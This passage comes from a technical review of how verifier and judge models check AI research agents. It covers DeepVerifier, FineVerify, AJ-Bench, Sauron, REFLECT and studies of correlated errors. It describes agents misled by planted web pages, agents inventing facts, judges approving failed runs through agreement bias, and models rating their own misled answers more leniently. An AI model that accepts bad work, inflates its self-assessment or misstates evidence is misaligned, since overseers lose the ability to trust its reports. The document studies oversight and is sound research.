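|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30 | 10 | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| No searches | 6 | 0 | 100% | 14.3% |
| No narrow questions | 20 | 3 | 87.0% | 47.6% |

The full system rejected 30 of the 42 wrong answers (71.4%), and 30 of its 40 rejections were correct (75.0%). It also accepted 38 right answers, so 68 of its 90 verdicts were correct, which matches the paper's reported accuracy of 75.6%. The same calculation gives the reported accuracies for the other two rows. A total of 90 also fits a separate result for these web questions, 28.89%, which is 26 out of 90.

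Without searches, the verifier caught obvious failures, such as a run where the agent's actions failed, but it accepted 36 of the 42 wrong answers. Many of these rested on secondary sources, overconfident claims or invented facts. The version without narrow questions had access to the same web, but it tended to solve the whole task again and so made the same reasoning errors as the agent.

47% of the answers were wrong before any checking. Among the answers the full system accepted, 24% were wrong, compared with 33% for the version without narrow questions and 43% for the version without searches.

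The full system's advantage depends on how harmful a false alarm is. It gave only slightly more correct verdicts than the version without narrow questions (68 against 65), and it rejected ten right answers where that version rejected three. The sample is also small, with 42 wrong answers, so the recall of 71% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 83%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet powered the agent and every version of the verifier, so the test measures the value of searches and narrow questions but not of using a different model. Wan and colleagues also send the verifier's objections back to the agent for another attempt, but the table covers only the verifier's verdicts.

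### Spending calls on searching or on verifying

Zeng and colleagues asked how best to use extra search calls on 100 BrowseComp questions. They first ran the agent eight times per question and took the most common answer. They could then either run the agent another 24 times and vote again, or have a verifier check the eight answers. The verifier used the same framework and search tools as the agent and differed only in its prompt, which told it to check a proposed answer and give a confidence score.

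| Model | Vote over 8 runs | Vote over 32 runs | Extra calls for more runs | 8 runs with a verifier | Extra calls for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 35.7% | 40.8% | About 560 | 45% | About 100 |
| K2 | About 10% | 15.2% | About 370 | 18% | About 77 |

Verifying improved accuracy roughly seven to ten times as much per call as searching did. The verifier's score weighted each run's vote, so an answer from one well-supported run could beat an answer from several weakly supported runs. For K2, taking the answer with the highest verifier score worked equally well.

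The comparison with voting makes the verifier look better than it is, because voting makes poor use of extra runs. With 16 runs, K2 found the right answer at least once for about 34% of the questions, but voting selected it for only about 12%, so almost any better way of choosing would have helped.

FineVerify's verifier breaks the question into separate conditions, searches for evidence on each, and labels each condition "supported", "not found" or "contradicted". An answer's score is the share of conditions labeled "supported". Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini four runs per question on four benchmarks. A single run was right 59.2% of the time, and a vote among the four runs was right 60.1% of the time. Choosing the run in which the agent reported the highest confidence raised accuracy to 65.8%, and FineVerify reached 67.4%. The new searches added only 1.6 points over the agent's own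 confidence, and 1.4 points with Gemini 3 Flash. The advantage grew with more runs on BrowseComp-Plus, where FineVerify reached 70.0% with sixteen runs.

In the same experiments, accuracy fell when the researchers counted a search that found nothing as support. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus dropped from 60.5% to 50.5%, and accuracy in the other three combinations of model and benchmark dropped by 2 to 4.5 points. Giving "not found" half credit made little difference.

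Both studies measure how well a verifier chooses among several answers, which is easier than judging one answer alone. A verifier that scored every wrong answer 0.8 and every right one 0.9 would choose perfectly, but if it accepted everything above 0.5, it would never reject a wrong answer. DeepVerifier's precision and recall are therefore more relevant to a user who receives only one answer.

A good searcher isn't necessarily a good verifier. Tongyi DeepResearch was the strongest open-source agent that Zeng and colleagues ran on BrowseComp, but it performed poorly as a verifier, so they had GLM-4.5 check its answers.

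### Judges with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers from the research modes of Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. One task asks for three films with the same 2024 release date in mainland China and the United States. The judge rules on each film separately, either with browsing tools or from the text alone.

The search part of the benchmark has 52 "Deep" tasks, which need several linked searches, and 9 "Wide" tasks, which need broad coverage. People labelled the Deep answers. Six language models labelled the Wide answers by majority vote, so those labels are less trustworthy. Each cell below gives the percentage without tools, then with them. F1 here treats acceptance as the positive case.

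| Judge and tasks | Right items accepted | Wrong items accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Deep | 50.7 → 82.6 | 20.6 → 36.1 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Wide | 69.8 → 82.6 | 44.3 → 40.6 | 63.7 → 72.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, Deep | 62.5 → 72.4 | 39.3 → 37.0 | 68.4 → 75.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, Wide | 63.2 → 58.9 | 39.8 → 17.7 | 60.8 → 65.9 |

F1 rises in every row, but the largest gain, 19 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the Deep tasks, is misleading. With tools, the model accepted far more of the right items, but also far more of the wrong ones. If we count rejections as the positive case, its precision rose from about 45% to 65%, its recall fell from 79% to 64%, and its F1 rose by only about 7 points. The model may have rejected whatever it couldn't confirm without tools, then used them to find pages that seemed to confirm some of the wrong items too.

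The F1 scores on the Deep tasks also need a baseline. The published rates imply that about two thirds of the items were right, so a judge that accepted everything would score about 80. Several strong models without tools scored only about 81.

More searching would not fix most of the remaining errors. Shi and colleagues examined the errors DeepSeek-V3.2 made with tools on the Deep tasks. In about 54% of cases, the model had the right evidence but reasoned badly from it, and in about 40% it misread what the tool returned. It skipped a necessary tool or used the wrong one in only about 6%.

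The benefit of tools also depends on how the judge works. When the researchers rebuilt the judge with ReAct, GPT-5 mini scored 51.1 on the Wide tasks with tools, compared with 60.8 without them.

### Establishing the evidence before the verdict

Sanayei and colleagues designed Sauron for judges that find the right evidence but draw the wrong conclusion. It searches the trace and the saved state of the agent's working environment, such as files and account data, not the web. Its procedure could apply equally well to pages from a new search.

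An investigator model looks for evidence with small queries that return only the relevant part of a source. It then submits each claim in the form

$$a = (x, t, \ell),$$

where $x$ is the claim, $t$ the type of evidence and $\ell$ the exact place where the evidence is. Sauron retrieves the text at $\ell$ and checks the claim against it. A program compares exact values. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model call judges it and sees only the claim and the cited text, not the investigator's reasoning. Rejected claims go back to the investigator with an explanation.

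The investigator can propose a verdict only after claims have been verified, and another component accepts the verdict only if those claims are sufficient. Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists the claims and their locations. If the investigator runs out of budget, the requirement counts as unmet.

In the plant run, the investigator might submit the claim "both sources give 2014 as the start of production" and cite steps 2 and 3. The check would retrieve the snippet with "production in 2016" and reject the claim before it could influence the verdict.

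The main test used 2,586 human-labelled requirements from 100 runs of a personal assistant. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96. The best alternative, Gandalf, which can't see the trace, reached 0.92. TRAIL is closer to research because 117 of its 148 traces come from GAIA. On those, Sauron found 73% of the error locations that people had marked, and TRAIL's own single-pass judge found 55%. However, that measure does not penalise extra locations. Sauron also cost about twice as much to run on TRAIL ($841 against $405).

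Checking the claims accounts for only a small part of the score. Removing this check lowered F1 by 0.03 and the cost by 40%, while removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. The receipts also let a person who doubts a verdict read a few cited passages instead of the whole run. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 of Sauron's disagreements with the human labels and found that only three concerned what the evidence showed, while the rest concerned how to read the requirement.

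A receipt proves only that a source contains a statement, which may still be false. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written by the agent could still cause the checks to give wrong results. Anyone can write text on the open web, so a receipt for a new search should also record the retrieval date and a copy of the page to let a reviewer judge the source as well as the quotation.

### Evidence the agent never looked for

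In an example published by Shi and colleagues, a judge checked whether *The Beekeeper* was released on the same day in both countries. It opened three pages that the answer had cited, found the date of January 12, 2024 on them, and accepted the item. Opening cited pages can catch misquotes, but it can't uncover a page that the agent never found.

To check the answer, the verifier has to search beyond the agent's sources. Huang and colleagues make this point about scientific reports, where a claim can match its cited paper even though the paper is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

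The verifier DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to understand a claim's context and plans a varied set of searches. It summarises the documents it finds, then asks further questions about each one to recover details that the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient and budget remains, it searches again. On its developers' own benchmark of claims from research reports, its accuracy was 27.5 points higher than that of SAFE, an older method that searches Google for each statement, and 14.3 points higher than that of a general research agent used as a verifier. *Autonomous Research Agents* mentions a benchmark called ReportBench, which compares cited statements with their sources and checks only uncited ones against the web.

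How a verifier chooses its searches affects which gaps it can find. DeepVerifier derives its questions from suspicious behaviour in the trace. It would probably flag the altered plant run for relying on a single trade blog, but if the agent had found a forged page that looked like an official record, DeepVerifier might find nothing to flag. FineVerify derives its questions from the conditions in the user's question, so it would check the start of production even if nothing in the trace looked suspicious. This approach takes more searches when a question has many conditions. A reasonable compromise would be to direct most searches at the weak points of the trace but always reserve one for the central claim.

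The verifier should first search without including the agent's answer in the query. A search for "first foreign plant production 2014" is more likely to return pages that repeat the agent's answer of 2014. A search for "first foreign plant start of production" leaves out the year, which gives a page with 2016 a better chance of appearing.

### The same search engine can return the same page

A new search helps only if it returns something the agent hasn't already found. Zeng and colleagues give their verifier the agent's search tools, and the search system *Traverse* (2026) gives its verifier the agent's search and browsing tools. FineVerify uses the same model and search tool to propose answers and to check them. When the tools are shared, a misleading page that ranks high for the agent's query will often rank high for the verifier's query too.

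In *Lazy Grounding*, the added records appeared in every xBench run examined, so a verifier using the same search tool and a similar query would almost certainly have retrieved them too.

A simple model shows how much the overlap matters. Take the wrong answers that an agent adopted from a misleading page. Let $o$ be the share of cases in which the verifier's search returns the same page, $a$ the chance that it accepts the answer when this happens, and $b$ the chance that it accepts the answer otherwise. The share of misses is

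$$oa + (1-o)b.$$

With invented values of 0.9 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$, the verifier misses 76% of cases when the overlap is 80%, and 34% when it is 20%. Only what the verifier retrieves changes between the two, not how well it reads. A verifier that misreads pages in the same way as the agent would also have a higher $a$.

The easiest precaution is to compare the web addresses of the new results with those the agent cited. If the new search returns the blog that the agent already cited, that result adds no new evidence about the date, and the receipt should record this. The same applies to a copy of the blog on another site. If the search returns nothing else, the verdict should be "unverified".

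A second search index could reduce the overlap, since two engines crawl and rank pages differently. It would help most against a page that someone had tuned for one engine's ranking, and less against a false date that dozens of sites had copied, because both indexes would contain it. Besides an index, the search tool used by Zeng and colleagues had a second model that selected and organised the text of the pages. With GLM-4.5 as the agent, accuracy on BrowseComp was 19% when K2 was the second model and 12% when GPT-4o-mini was, although the number of calls was similar. A verifier that used a new index but kept the agent's page-reading model could therefore repeat that model's misreadings.

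Checking primary records is more direct. For the plant, the verifier could open the annual report on the company's website instead of relying on a ranked list. DeepVerifier's questions allow this because each one names a source. The ablation supports this approach only indirectly. The narrow questions raised the number of wrong answers caught from 20 to 30, but Wan and colleagues didn't test the choice of source separately. A company may also date its plant from the opening ceremony or have a reason to make a project look on time, and many questions have no official record.

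Saved copies help with pages that change. If someone edits a forum thread shortly before the run, as in the WARP experiment, the verifier can compare the live page with a web archive's copy from the previous month. An older copy can't correct a page that was wrong from the day it went online, so an archive of the altered trade blog would return the same wrong date.

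## How much a separate model adds

DeepVerifier ran on the same model as the agent it checked, yet it caught far more wrong answers once it could search. New evidence can therefore help a great deal even when the model stays the same. Developers who bring in a different model also hope that it won't repeat the agent's mistakes. Whether it repeats them depends on how different the two models are and on what caused the mistakes.

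### Four degrees of separation

| Who reviews the run | What this removes | What the reviewer still shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The same run, asked to review itself | Nothing | Earlier commitments, weights, training data |
| The same model in a new context | Commitment to earlier steps | Weights, training data |
| Another model of the same family | Identical weights as well | Much of the training data and method |
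| A model from another developer | The developer's own data and methods as well | Public text that most developers use |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. The first row does not meet this report's definition of a verifier, but it is the baseline for the others. None of the four reviewers changes the pages the agent retrieved, so if the trade blog gives a false year, all four read it unless they search elsewhere.

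A new context may also remove less than the table suggests if the verifier reads the agent's reasoning, which can sway its verdict.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared three of these degrees on code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 30 pieces, and each contained five planted errors. Claude's reviews had an F1 of 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is confounded because only the reviewer in the original session saw the request behind the piece. The records of Claude's own reviews were also incomplete, and Song left out one set as unreliable.

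Self-review can still help when the agent can recompute a result. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave mathematical agents false tool results, and a compulsory round of reflection recovered much of the lost accuracy. The test used only 31 problems and two Claude models. The agents could also consult a fresh copy of the model, but this was optional while reflection was compulsory, so the test doesn't show which kind of review works better.

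SearchGEO, the test with planted product recommendations, provides indirect evidence about using a verifier from the same family as the agent. Chen and colleagues found that the planted pages misled Gemini 3.1 Pro in 56 of 264 cases. Gemini 3 Flash was also misled in 38 of those 56 (68%), compared with 31% of all cases. For DeepSeek's two models, the corresponding figures were 79% and 20%. Some of this overlap must come from cases that are hard for any model, and the study doesn't report the overlap between families. Still, a model from the same family looks like a poor choice for catching this type of error.

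### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose an agent gets 20% of its answers wrong and a verifier misses 10% of ordinary errors. If all the errors are ordinary, 2% of the agent's answers are errors that the verifier misses.

Now suppose that half of the errors come from misleading sources, and that these sources fool the verifier 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong. The verifier misses 10 of the 100 ordinary errors and 80 of the 100 others, so 90 wrong answers slip through, or 9% of the total. In general, the share is

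$$w\,\big[(1-h)\,m + h f\big],$$

where $w$ is the agent's error rate, $h$ the share of errors that come from misleading sources, $m$ the verifier's miss rate on ordinary errors and $f$ its miss rate on the rest.

This verifier would miss 10% of errors in a test with only ordinary errors, but 45% in use. Halving $m$, its miss rate on ordinary errors, would reduce the share that slips through only from 9% to 8.5%, while halving $f$ would reduce it to 5%.

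The same applies to adding a second verifier and rejecting any answer that either rejects. If the second has the same miss rates but its misses are independent of the first's, 6.5% of answers wrongly pass both. If the same sources mislead both, 8.1% do. The second verifier will also add false alarms, which this calculation leaves out.

All these numbers are invented. The two that matter most, $h$ and $f$, are also the hardest to measure, because someone has to identify the misleading sources that both models missed.

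### How models rate their own misled answers

SearchGEO directly compares self-rating with outside rating. Chen and colleagues had each of 13 models rate the credibility of its own answers from 0 to 1, and had GPT-5.4-mini rate the same answers without telling it whether an attack had taken place. The table covers the questions about consumer technology. Answers that recommended the planted product are labeled misled, and the rest resisted.

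| Answers | Number | Mean self-rating | Mean rating by the auditor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled | 189 | 0.609 | 0.297 | 0.312 |
| Resisted | 669 | 0.796 | 0.747 | 0.049 |

The models nearly agreed with the auditor on the resisted answers, so they were not lenient about everything they wrote. They rated their misled answers 0.187 lower than their resisted ones, while the auditor rated them 0.450 lower. Across all four subjects in the test, the auditor's mean rating was 0.393 for misled answers and 0.788 for resisted ones.

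We can't tell from these averages how many misled answers either rater would have caught. For that we would need a cut-off and the share of answers on each side of it. The raters' task also differed from a verifier's. They saw only the question and the answer, and they were told to judge whether the answer *appeared* credible, not whether it was correct.

The gap can't come from commitment to earlier steps, because each model saw only the question and the answer when it rated its own answers. It may come from the model's weights and training, but the choice of auditor matters too. The auditor, GPT-5.4-mini, had drafted the planted pages and was one of the models they hardly ever misled. A more easily misled auditor might have given higher ratings.

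The products were also invented, so the auditor may have marked down the brands because it didn't recognize them. An answer that says production started in 2014 instead of 2016 contains no such clue. The result is a good reason not to rely on an agent's confidence in its own answer, but it doesn't show that a separate model would detect a wrong date.

### Agreement bias

A verifier from another developer can still approve an agent's work too readily. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this agreement bias. They collected about 1,300 runs by agents that operate websites and desktop programs, and had 14 model configurations judge each run from its screenshots and actions. In one example, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The judge approved the run even though the agent had only searched for the product and put the first result in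 the cart, without comparing prices or checking out.

The remedy has two steps. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screen, and describes how someone would normally complete such a task. It then reads the whole run alongside that description. In the table, the true-negative rate is the share of failed runs that the judge rejected, which this report calls recall.

| Judge | True-negative rate: before → after | Successful runs accepted: before → after |
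|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% |

The judge catches more failures when it writes its expectations before seeing the run. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 47% of the failed runs. This rose to 71% when it wrote its expectations and its verdict in two separate steps, but only to 49% when it wrote both in a single response with the run already in view. The judge seems to fit its expectations to whatever the agent did when it has already seen the run. A majority vote over eight verdicts rejected 48% of the failed runs, and adding only a web search tool resulted in 44%.

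Web search helped DeepVerifier far more, probably because the tasks were different. A search can show when a plant began production but not whether an agent pressed the right button. Research traces are also mostly text, so these percentages don't apply to them directly.

Newer studies of text-based judging find a similar tendency, though not in every model. In Sheshanarayana and Goli's 2026 experiments, hiding steps produced far more misses than false alarms. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning text made most of the weaker judges more lenient but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 stricter. It therefore makes sense to measure agreement bias in each verifier before correcting for it, since the correction could make a strict verifier worse.

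The two-step method should be easy to try on research traces. Before reading the plant run, the verifier would write down what evidence could settle the question, namely a source that names this plant and gives the year production began. The verifier would then be less likely to accept "opened in 2014".

### How alike the errors of different models are

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of how similar they are. The measure CAPA, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed for multiple-choice questions, corrects for this:

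$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models give to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Different wrong answers count as disagreement. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

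Suppose two models each choose one of four options and are right 80% of the time. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is $(0.800 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653)$, or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%).

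The effect also appeared across model families, so a judge from another developer may still have the same blind spots. Goel and colleagues also report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Song cites a similar result from Kim and colleagues, who analysed over 350 models in 2025. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

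*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) extends this to tasks without fixed options. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Leaving out questions whose outcome the models might have seen in training made little difference. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from other work, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

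*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a finding more relevant to verifiers. In public records of judges' verdicts, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, each fooled at least six of eight language model judges. When many judges accept the same wrong answers, a majority vote can accept more of them than a single judge would. Suppose half of the wrong answers each convince 70% of judges, and the other half each convince 10%. A single judge accepts 40% of the wrong answers on average, but the majority of a large panel accepts 50%.

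The panel also accepts more right answers, so the outcome depends on which group grows faster. If $F_1$ and $T_1$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that one judge accepts, and $F_k$ and $T_k$ the shares that a majority of $k$ judges accepts, the accepted answers become less reliable when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

In the example, $F_k/F_1$ is 1.25. If the panel accepts 88% of right answers, up from 80% with one judge, $T_k/T_1$ is only 1.1, so the extra judges make things worse. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. The formula describes a system that picks one of many accepted answers, but the warning about majority votes also applies to a single answer.

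None of these studies gave the judges a search trace. Evidence in the trace could make the judges' errors less alike, since a judge that lacks the knowledge can find the relevant passage there. But a misleading page could make their errors more alike, because it gives every judge the same reason to accept a wrong answer.

### A weaker outsider or a stronger relative

Suppose a developer can use only one verifier. A strong model from the agent's own family misses 5% of ordinary errors and 80% of those caused by misleading sources, while a weaker model from another developer misses 30% of both. At these invented rates, the weaker model catches more errors overall only if more than a third of the agent's errors come from misleading sources.

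The outsider's advantage depends entirely on the assumption that misleading sources fool it less often, and a weaker model may lack the ability to see through them. In the experiment by Andrade and colleagues, ability mattered more than origin. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash had carried out the web tasks, and these are the results for five of its judges without the two-step method:

| Judge | Relation to the agent | Failed runs rejected | Successful runs accepted |
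|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Same family, weaker | 28% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Other developer, weaker | 31% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same model | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | Other developer | 52% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | Other developer, stronger | 71% | 83% |

The weaker model from a different family caught far fewer failures than the agent's own model did, and barely more than the weaker model from the agent's family. GPT-5 was allowed the most reasoning before its verdict, which explains some of its lead; when allowed as much, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 55% of failed runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, two agents that succeeded about equally often, and rejected 63% of the failed runs from each. Sharing a family with the agent made no visible difference there.

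Song found a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not perform significantly differently from Claude in a new session, but the two found partly different errors. Two Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, compared with 56.7% for one review by Claude and one by an outside model. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability as much as from combining different models.

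The best argument for using a weaker, separate model as the verifier is that it may be misled less often by bad sources. In SearchGEO, planted pages misled the small GPT-5.4-nano in 6.4% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.2%. Those models were answering questions rather than checking answers, but the gap suggests that resistance to bad sources doesn't simply increase with general ability.

A developer should therefore start with verifiers that are at least about as capable as the agent, and choose the one that shares the agent's errors least often. Which company made a verifier is only a rough guide to this. A more direct test is to count how many of the agent's own wrong answers each candidate accepts, including some that came from misleading sources.

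## How often verifiers find faults planted in a trace

A developer has to know which answers are wrong before counting how many of them a verifier accepts. Benchmarks of short factual questions come with an answer key, but a market study of video editing software has none, and two good researchers could write quite different reports on the same market.

A tester can take a sound trace, put an error into one step, and ask the verifier to judge the result. This works even if nobody knows what the ideal report looks like, because the tester knows that the edited trace is worse than the original and which step contains the error.

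Suppose the agent in the plant run had opened the company's report, written at step 4 that production began in 2016, and answered 2016. A tester could change step 4 to "both sources give 2014" and leave the rest unchanged. The trace would then contain a known misreading but still end with the correct answer, which is unlikely after a real misreading. Planted faults don't affect later steps, whereas the agents in TELBench often carried their own errors forward.

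### How REFLECT plants its faults

*Time to REFLECT* introduces REFLECT, a benchmark of this kind. Its traces come from two open research agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and its reports come from DR Tulu and an existing benchmark. For each case, a language model edits one step or one passage to plant one of 17 types of fault. The edit must be small and plausible, so that a judge can't recognise it by its length or formatting.

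Two annotators then confirmed that the edited version contained the fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major problem. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.86. The benchmark has 140 cases with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its tool use and 200 in its final report.

In one case, an agent looking for dark matter results already had those from the XENONnT experiment and then searched for those from another experiment, PandaX-4T. In the edited version, it searched for XENONnT again. In a report on selenium in crops, the editor changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound. Another edit swapped two citation numbers, and another changed "admits" to "admit". Hardly anyone would reject a report for that last grammatical error, but it counts as much as the other faults.

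Some edits also leave visible signs in the text. In a run about tax rates, the editor inserted an invented Congressional Budget Office statistic between "U.S." and "federal taxes", splitting the sentence. A judge could mark that step down for its grammar without noticing that the statistic was invented.

The original runs may contain errors, because the researchers only required that the target fault be absent from the place they edited. If a run already has a more serious problem elsewhere, a judge could reasonably give the original and the edited version the same low score.

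### Why 50% is not the chance line

In the main test, each judge scores the original and the edited version separately. It succeeds only if the original gets the strictly higher score. With $\xi_i^\star$ the original run in case $i$, $\tilde{\xi}_i$ the edited one and $S$ the judge's score,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big[S(\xi_i^\star) > S(\tilde{\xi}_i)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

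A judge scores a whole trace by averaging four marks from 1 to 5, for coherence, agreement with the evidence, density of information and synthesis. Suppose it gives the original trace 4, 4, 3 and 4, an average of 3.75. If it gives the edited trace the same marks, the tie counts as a failure. If it lowers just one of the edited trace's marks by a point, the result counts as a success.

A judge that can't tell the two versions apart will therefore often score well below 50%. If it gives equal scores in a share $t$ of the cases and otherwise favours either version at random, its expected accuracy is

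$$\frac{1-t}{2}.$$

A verifier that ties in 60% of cases and chooses at random in the rest would have an accuracy of 20%, since ties count as wrong. Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 0.0% on the 140 reasoning faults, almost certainly because it kept giving both versions the same score. If it had often chosen between them at random, it would have been right some of the time.

This makes a middling accuracy hard to interpret. A judge with 46% accuracy could have given both versions the same score in nearly all the other cases, which would make it very reliable when its scores differ. It could also have scored the faulty version higher in most of those cases, which would make its scores close to noise.

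Ranking accuracy also differs from recall. As with choosing among several answers, a judge can rank two runs correctly and still accept both. A judge that gives both runs a 2 fails the ranking test, even though it would have rejected the faulty run.

### Which faults the judges missed

The researchers tested 14 models. The best accuracy was 45.7% on reasoning faults (GPT-OSS-120B), 54.5% on tool-use faults and 47.5% on report faults (both GPT-5.3-Codex). The table gives the best result of any model for each kind of fault:

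| Part of the run | Fault | Cases | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reflection that adds nothing | 40 | 57.5% |
| Reasoning | Repeated searches without progress | 29 | 48.3% |
| Reasoning | Evidence left out or invented | 71 | 38.0% |
| Tool use | Wrong tool | 11 | 90.9% |
| Tool use | Wrong or missing search terms, or irrelevant results | 67 | 59.7% |
| Tool use | Claims that the retrieved sources don't support | 54 | 51.9% |
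| Report | Missing or irrelevant content | 58 | 43.1% |
| Report | Bad citations, missing support or false facts | 83 | 51.8% |
| Report | Poor language | 30 | 50.0% |
| Report | Incoherence | 29 | 65.5% |

Each row reports the best of 14 models, so these figures are somewhat flattering, and the 90.9% is 10 cases out of 11. Even so, the judges had particular trouble with faults that require comparing a statement with its source. When the editor had removed or invented evidence in the reasoning, no model reached 40%. A judge can notice that an agent used the wrong tool by looking at one step, but it has to go back to a cited page to notice that the page doesn't support a claim.

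The ranking of the judges is less informative. On reasoning faults, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 19.3%, but on tool use Claude Opus 4.7 led by 53.0% to 27.3%. This may be because some models spread their scores more widely and so have fewer ties, which would raise their accuracy even if some of the spread were random. In tool use, GPT-5.3-Codex beat Claude Opus 4.7 by two cases.

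The overall accuracy also isn't an estimate of how many real faults a judge would catch, because the researchers chose roughly similar numbers of most fault types, while real agents make some mistakes much more often than others.

The newest judges in this test were GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all from early 2026. The test predates Codex 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which lead the two tests of finished papers described below.

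### Judging one step at a time

The researchers also had four of the models judge a single step of the trace or a single passage of the report. Each cell below gives accuracy for the whole trace or report, then for the single step or passage. The trace columns cover reasoning faults only. "Marks" means the judge gave separate marks on several criteria, which the paper calls a rubric, and "one score" means a single overall score from 1 to 10.

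| Judge | Trace, marks | Trace, one score | Report, marks | Report, one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 → 20.0 | 3.6 → 25.7 | 14.5 → 34.0 | 10.5 → 25.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 → 21.4 | 0.0 → 34.3 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 14.5 → 37.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 → 55.7 | 22.9 → 56.4 | 38.0 → 55.3 | 32.0 → 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 → 55.4 | 25.0 → 55.7 | 32.5 → 56.9 | 12.5 → 23.2 |

Accuracy rose in all 16 comparisons, by 19 to 34 points for traces and 3 to 24 points for reports. A small fault probably changes the score of one step more than the score of a run with dozens of steps. Judging the whole run still worked better for some faults that take context to detect, such as a report that gradually drifts from its topic.

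However, the step-by-step judge appears to get considerable help. Its prompt contains the question, the trace up to a certain point and one "candidate next step" to evaluate. In this test, the candidate seems to be either the edited step or the original, so the judge only has to recognize that something is wrong with a given step, not locate the fault in the trace.

A verifier in use has to judge every step, and it can raise a false alarm on any sound one. If it wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, the chance that it objects to at least one in a run of 30 sound steps is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. The paired scores in REFLECT don't measure how serious this problem is, because they involve no decision to accept or reject.

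A fairer test would have the judge score every step of both versions without telling it which step differs. The tester could then compare the lowest score in each version, or check whether the edited step got the lowest score. This would probably reduce the gain, though it's hard to say by how much.

Even when the edited step was singled out, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give it a lower score in about 44% of cases. Some of the planted faults may be too minor to affect a score out of five, but the judges evidently struggle with more than finding the right step.

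### Rubrics, and choosing among several runs

In the same table, separate marks helped every judge on reports, with the largest gain, 33.7 points, going to Gemini 3.1 Pro on single passages. On traces, they raised GPT-5.4 from 22.9% to 37.1% when it judged the whole run, but lowered Qwen3-32B from 34.3% to 21.4% when it judged one step. The researchers suggest that a weaker judge can't keep several criteria apart while it follows a long trace.

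Some of the benefit may come from fewer ties, because the average of four marks from 1 to 5 has 17 possible values, while a single score from 1 to 10 has ten. Asking the judge to reason before scoring reports mainly helped the stronger models, and the effect on traces was mixed.

The judges did worse when they had to pick the original from a set that also contained four to seven edited versions, especially when they were judging traces. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a judge that preferred the original to each edited version 55% of the time, independently, would prefer it to all of four versions only 9% of the time. The result still matters for a service that runs its agent several times and keeps the run with the best score.

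The highest accuracies came from setups that used more compute, in which the judge saw both versions side by side and reasoned about them before deciding. Those results don't apply to a verifier that receives only one run, because it has no clean copy for comparison.

### Higher scores on finished papers

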